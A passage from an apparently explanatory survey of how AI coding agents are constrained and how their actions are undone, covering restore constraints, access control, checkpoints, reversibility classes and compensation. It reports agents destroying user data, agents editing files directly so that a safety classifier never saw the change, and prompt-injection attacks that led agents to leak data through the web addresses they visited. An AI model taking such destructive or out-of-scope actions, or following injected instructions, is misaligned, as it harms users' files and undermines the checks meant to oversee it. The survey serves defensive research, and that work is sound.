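Weld and Etzioni called an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves. They considered the question "Do you really want to delete all your files?" a primitive form of vigilance. To generalize it, they proposed giving each constraint an argument that specifies whose actions it covers. If the argument is "self", the constraint restricts only the agent. If it is "Sam", the agent also tries to stop Sam from violating the constraint, and if it is "everyone", the agent tries to stop all people and all other agents.

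Because such an agent does not know Sam's goals, it may undo his work or tidy up before he has finished. If its information is incomplete, it might also neglect its orders and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

The idea is more practical when one agent works for another. Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a subagent, which receives its instructions as if they came from a user. A gate inside the subagent would therefore treat any delegated deletion as authorized. To prevent this, the classifier checks the task before the main agent delegates it, and can block it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent returns its work, but can then only add a warning.

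A service can protect its data without monitoring its users or knowing their goals. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, now applies equally to people, agents and scripts.

### Would access control be enough?

Perhaps none of this theory is necessary. Limits on access would have prevented the losses at PocketOS and Replit. A sandbox that allowed writes only to the mirror, and checked where each path actually led, would have stopped the Windows script at the first junction. For the most damaging accidents on record, such limits would have worked better than a classifier, so it makes sense to put them in place first.

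But they cannot keep the agent away from the things it has to change. William Baude wanted new page numbers in his lecture notes, so the agent needed to write to the notes. Nick Davidov wanted his wife's desktop organized. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had to delete files from a disk that also held irreplaceable ones. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that real terminal work may legitimately require writing, running programs and using outside services.

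Current products check little of what an agent does inside the area it is permitted to change. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent edit files and run local commands within a chosen folder, so it can delete the folder's contents without approval. In Ji and colleagues' test of Claude Code, 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents edited the underlying files directly. The gate missed 92.9 percent of the out-of-scope actions in these tasks.

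Tighter limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who lose patience turn the protection off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Credentials for a single task would be narrower, but somebody has to work out which objects the task covers. Most of the requests in the study by Yang and colleagues lacked that information.

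Ordinary permissions also cannot express the tape constraint. They can allow or forbid deletion in the drafts folder, but the rule "only files that are on tape" depends on the state at the moment of the call. An administrator could replace the agent's right to delete with a tool that archives a file, verifies the copy and then removes the original. The tool would evade the violation every time, without a planner and regardless of what information the model had about the disk. However, it would have to be the agent's only means of destroying a file, and an agent that can edit the thesis can still save an empty page over it.

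## Restore goals and undoing what an agent did

Many useful actions make changes that nobody minds as long as the agent undoes them afterward. For example, a softbot may have to uncompress an old mail file to search it. Weld and Etzioni defined restore constraints for such cases, comparing them to hanging up phones and closing drawers. They called an agent tidy if it always obeys these constraints.

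### The definition of a restore constraint

Let G be the goal that the user's order sets. The actions A₁ to Aₙ satisfy restore(C) if the following holds for every substitution θ:

> if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

A restore constraint requires every instance of its condition that was true at the start to be true after the last action, unless the agent's goal implies that it is false. Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress a compressed file but must compress it again before finishing. If the goal is to uncompress report.txt, the constraint exempts that file but still covers all the others.

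The exception is narrow. If the agent has to uncompress a file to print it and then cannot compress it again, the result breaks the restore constraint, because compression is not part of the goal. The agent should still print the file, because an order takes priority over a restore constraint.

Like don't-disturb constraints, restore constraints do not cover damage that already existed, and they cannot contradict one another.

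### Planning the clean-up

The 1994 planner works in two phases. In the first, it looks for a safe plan that achieves the goal and ignores tidiness. In the second, it goes through the actions in that plan, applies the violation test to each effect, and adds clean-up goals. For an order to print a compressed file called old-mail, this works as follows:

1. The planner finds a plan with two steps, uncompress(old-mail) and print(old-mail).
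2. The violation test shows that the first step makes "old-mail is compressed" false. This was true at the start, so the planner adds it as a new goal.
3. The planner achieves the new goal by adding compress(old-mail) after the printing step.

If old-mail had not been compressed at the start, the second step would have added no goal. If an action uncompresses a whole directory, the planner adds a separate goal for each file that was compressed before. It also checks the clean-up actions, since wiping a kitchen counter may put crumbs on a clean floor. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

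This method can miss a tidy plan. On Unix, `zcat old-mail | lpr` prints the text without changing the compressed file. If the first phase chooses `uncompress` instead, the larger file may fill the disk, and the second phase then fails because `compress` has no room to write its output. The planner could go back and try other ways of achieving the original goal, but Weld and Etzioni warned that it might have to search through all of them. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) instead makes tidiness part of the main search. It penalizes differences between the initial and final facts, and minimizes the sum of these penalties and the action costs. Such a planner can find the `zcat` plan, but it has to search for the plan with the lowest total, which Weld and Etzioni had hoped to avoid.

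They expected the problem to be rare because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. For example, `compress` undoes `uncompress`. People have also made many environments easy to tidy, for instance by programming reversible commands or installing dishwashers. They also conjectured that a planner can usually achieve clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier progress. If both assumptions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

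### Resources that an order uses up

"To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs," Weld and Etzioni wrote, and asked how many. A don't-disturb constraint on eggs would forbid the omelet, and a restore constraint would require the agent to make the broken eggs whole again, which is impossible. They therefore proposed marking valuable resources with min-consume, so that the agent would use as little of them as possible. They gave no formal definition or algorithm and hoped to learn from planning research on managing resources.

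A planner may have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least of a resource. Two min-consume constraints can also conflict, for example if one plan uses less tape and another uses less paper. The user would then need a utility function that specifies how much paper a tape is worth. A fixed limit, such as two tapes per order, avoids both problems, although the agent might use two tapes when one would do.

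### Inverse actions, checkpoints and compensation

People now use "undo" for three different operations:

| Operation | What happens | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse action | Further actions reverse the change exactly | A suitable action, and often a record of the old value | Renaming a file back |
| Return to a checkpoint | A saved copy replaces the current state | A copy from before the change that includes everything it affected | Restoring a project folder |
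| Compensation | Further actions make up for an effect that remains | A remedy that the people affected accept | Sending a correction after a wrong email |

The 1994 clean-up algorithm plans inverse actions. In planning research, a reverse plan is a sequence of actions that undoes another action. According to *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), deciding whether an action has a reverse plan that works from every possible state is NP-complete, even if the plan has to be reasonably short. This means no known method is fast in all cases.

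Some actions have no such plan. The command `chmod 600 paper.tex` makes a file private whether the whole group or only the owner could edit it before, so the new state doesn't show which permissions to restore. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses a more general fact, that if an action changes something its preconditions do not specify, no single reverse plan is guaranteed to work from every state. An agent that has recorded the old permissions can still restore them.

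Undoing an action can also cost too much. Canonaco and colleagues describe a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. After the agent places an order, getting the item back in the cart costs 3 if it has not shipped, because the agent must cancel the order, search again and add the item. If it has shipped, the cost is at least 12. But the item may sell out before the agent can add it, forcing the agent to search again any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the cost of recovery is guaranteed to stay within a small limit, and ask a person otherwise.

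The researchers looked for plans to undo 1,871 actions in standard planning problems. For 383 actions, they found a plan with a guaranteed maximum cost. For another 506, they found a plan that eventually succeeds but has no upper limit on its cost. They proved that 158 actions were irreversible, and their tests could not classify 813.

The idea of compensation comes from databases, where researchers proposed the saga pattern in 1987. It divides a long transaction into smaller ones, each paired with a transaction that compensates for its effects. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this to agents whose users change their minds during a task. The agent goes back to its first step that conflicts with the new request, reverses or compensates for that step and the later ones, and continues. In 1,008 runs, this gave results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6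 times as many completed steps. The tools were simulated, so the test does not show whether a real airline or bank would accept the compensating actions.

### What the checkpoints of coding agents leave out

A checkpoint can restore only what it contains. Documentation from Anthropic, Tabnine and IBM, along with Nous Research's *checkpoints and rollback* and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, shows how much this varies:

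| Agent | What its checkpoints cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Changes made with its file-editing tools | Changes made by shell commands and most subagents |
| Tabnine | Changes made with its file-editing tools | Shell commands, and all changes when the user has switched approvals off |
| IBM Bob | The project at the start of a task and before each edit | No automatic checkpoint before a command |
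| Hermes Agent, from Nous Research | The directory before edits and before listed commands such as `rm` and `mv` | Destructive programs that are not on the list |
| Replit Agent | Code, project files, the conversation and connected databases | Effects on services outside the app |

Claude Code's checkpoints cannot undo deletions made by shell commands or scripts, which caused the worst accidents with that product. The checkpoints also skip symbolic and hard links. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

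According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, restoring a checkpoint also deletes files that the agent has created since then with its editing tools. The user usually wants this, unless they have started working in one of those files.

### Planarian

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines checkpoints of the agent's own machine with compensation for remote services. A statepoint is a saved version of both the machine and the remote services. In the paper's example, an agent installs software, saves a statepoint, creates a file and registers the file in a remote database. Returning to the statepoint removes the file and the database entry but keeps the software. Restoring only the machine would remove the file but leave its database entry.

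The local part runs in a container. To save a statepoint, Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish and freezes the container's processes. It saves the memory that has changed since the last statepoint and takes a snapshot of the file system, which copies no data at that moment. It also records how many remote requests the agent has made, then lets the processes continue.

A remote service may not offer snapshots, so Planarian sends the agent's requests through a proxy. The current version supports SQL databases. When the agent asks to change some rows, the proxy runs three statements as one transaction:

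1. It saves the old contents of the rows.
2. It makes the requested change.
3. It records which rows the change affected.

To roll back, Planarian undoes the logged changes in reverse order, writing the old rows back and deleting the new ones. It then restores the local files and processes. The proxy rejects any request it could not undo.

Planarian can also start a second container from the same statepoint, so an agent can try two approaches at once. Each branch has its own files and processes. Both can keep using a remote database only if it supports separate branches. Otherwise, Planarian cuts the new container off from the database so the two attempts do not interfere.

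In tests, saving statepoints added 1 percent to the duration of nine system-administration tasks and at most about 3 percent to 16 software-build tasks and 50 database tasks. Full snapshots added 20 percent to the system-administration tasks and 59 percent to the software builds. In the game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier statepoints scored 15 times as high as one that could not. Part of this gain came from snapshots changing the game's timing, since an agent with snapshots but no way to return to them also scored higher. Guo and colleagues did not test recovery from accidents like those that coding agents have caused.

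### Reversibility Classes

Instead of saving state, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, try to establish in advance whether anyone could undo a tool call. POLAR, the gate described earlier, searches for a way back at each call. Waghmare and Sufi wrote a registry that assigns each tool to one of five classes:

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
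| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act alone | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Making a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Unstaging changes in Git |
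| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Changing rows in a database |

Exact restoration is possible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the right to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet the first requirement but not the other two. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unknown call counts as R4.

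The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. It places 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore in R4, the least reversible class. This does not fit Weld and Etzioni's expectation that most actions are reversible, but these figures count tools rather than calls, and an agent may call a restorable tool far more often than the others.

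Waghmare and Sufi could compare the registry's classes for 481 of the tools with the hints that the tools' servers supply. When they converted the hints to classes, 118 tools got a different class from the registry's, higher for 85 and lower for 33, partly because the hints cannot express compensation. For 20 tools, the hints would let an agent act without approval where the registry requires it, and for 41 they would require approval where the registry does not.

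The registry may be wrong in many of these cases, since it was drafted with AI assistance and has not been independently checked. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. For most of the tools, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review is not an independent measure of accuracy either. Some disagreements came from unclear definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as telling an outsider. Disagreement was greatest for R1, where errors matter most. The review confirmed only one of the 31 tools in that class and put the other 30 in classes that require approval.

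Waghmare and Sufi also applied their gate to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, all with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of these, an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 they could identify the harmful action. They counted how often each policy would have asked for approval:

| Policy | Harmful actions it would have stopped to ask about, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
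|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved destination. This rule accounts for all 11 additional harmful actions, because an agent can leak data through the web addresses it visits. In this test, the classes themselves made almost no difference compared with asking before every change. They would save more approvals if more changes were restorable. When Waghmare and Sufi assumed a saved copy before certain file edits, they could restore all 15 eligible files, but only one of those edits came from an ordinary run.

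### When a colleague has worked on the same thing

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody else makes a change between the agent's edit and the undo. They tried three methods on four versions of a text file. One restored the whole file from a copy, and another did so only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to tell the agent's edit apart from later ones. The results were the same for all four versions:

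| What the colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Does nothing, so both edits remain | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Does nothing | Does nothing |

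The usual way to undo a Git commit is to move the branch back by one commit. If a colleague has added a commit on top of the agent's, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file stays on the disk. Checking first that the latest commit is still the agent's prevents this. The same undo also lost Git's record of an unfinished merge, although the registry lists commits as restorable.

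In the SQLite database, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact starting state but also destroyed the colleague's row. For changes to existing rows, a conditional update was safer because it restored the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written, and otherwise kept the colleague's newer value. The tests did not include changes made at the same instant as the undo.

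Deleting the table satisfies the 1994 definition of restore, because everything that was true at the start is true again at the end. Weld and Etzioni's clean-up algorithm undoes only the effects of the agent's own actions, so it would not delete a separate file that a colleague had saved in the meantime. But it would delete the table, which the agent created, along with the colleague's row. The row did not exist when the user gave the order, so a don't-disturb constraint on rows would protect it only under the stricter rule that compares neighboring states.

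Planarian has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the part of the database the agent uses. If somebody did, writing the old rows back could overwrite their changes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when there are several agents, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Hermes Agent's ordinary rollback keeps the user's edits, and a separate option restores everything.

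### Disclosure, sent messages and payments

Suppose an agent makes a salary list readable to everyone for one minute, and an employee copies it. Making the file private again satisfies restore(private(f)), but the employee still has the copy. A rule about privacy therefore has to be a don't-disturb constraint. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4 for this reason, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. If the agent leaks a password, the user can change it, but this does not undo anything somebody has already done with it.

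Messages and payments often have "no literal undo" because the agent does not own them, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). A refund needs the recipient's cooperation and may arrive too late, for example after the payer has missed a rent payment. Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

Returning to a checkpoint can make such errors worse. If an agent pays an invoice and the user then rewinds the session to before the payment, the agent loses its record of it and may pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Many services reject duplicate requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that a language model writes a different request after the rewind, so the service may not recognize it as a duplicate. When Planarian restores the machine, it keeps the conversation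 and tells the agent which state the machine is now in.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that several recent systems log what has already been sent but still depend on what the outside service allows. Delaying these actions is safer. For example, an agent can write all its emails as drafts and send them at the end, after the user has read them. Until then, deleting a draft undoes it completely.

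### Backups within the agent's reach

A backup does not help if the call that destroys the original also destroys the copy, as happened when PocketOS lost its volume. The 1994 planner's rule for evading a violation covers this case if the planner's model of the call includes its effect on the backups.

The copy also has to survive the agent's other calls. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete or overwrite. The same is true of Hermes Agent's checkpoints, which are in the user's home directory. Zhong and colleagues designed their file system, YoloFS, to avoid this problem. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the original files as they were until the user accepts the changes. The agent's commands cannot reach the originals or accept the changes.

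A backup must also last until somebody notices the loss. Claude Code normally deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one. In the public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 10 percent of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm only later. Among the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 31 percent described an easy recovery, 29 percent described a recovery that took substantial effort, and 40 percent described a permanent loss of at least some data.
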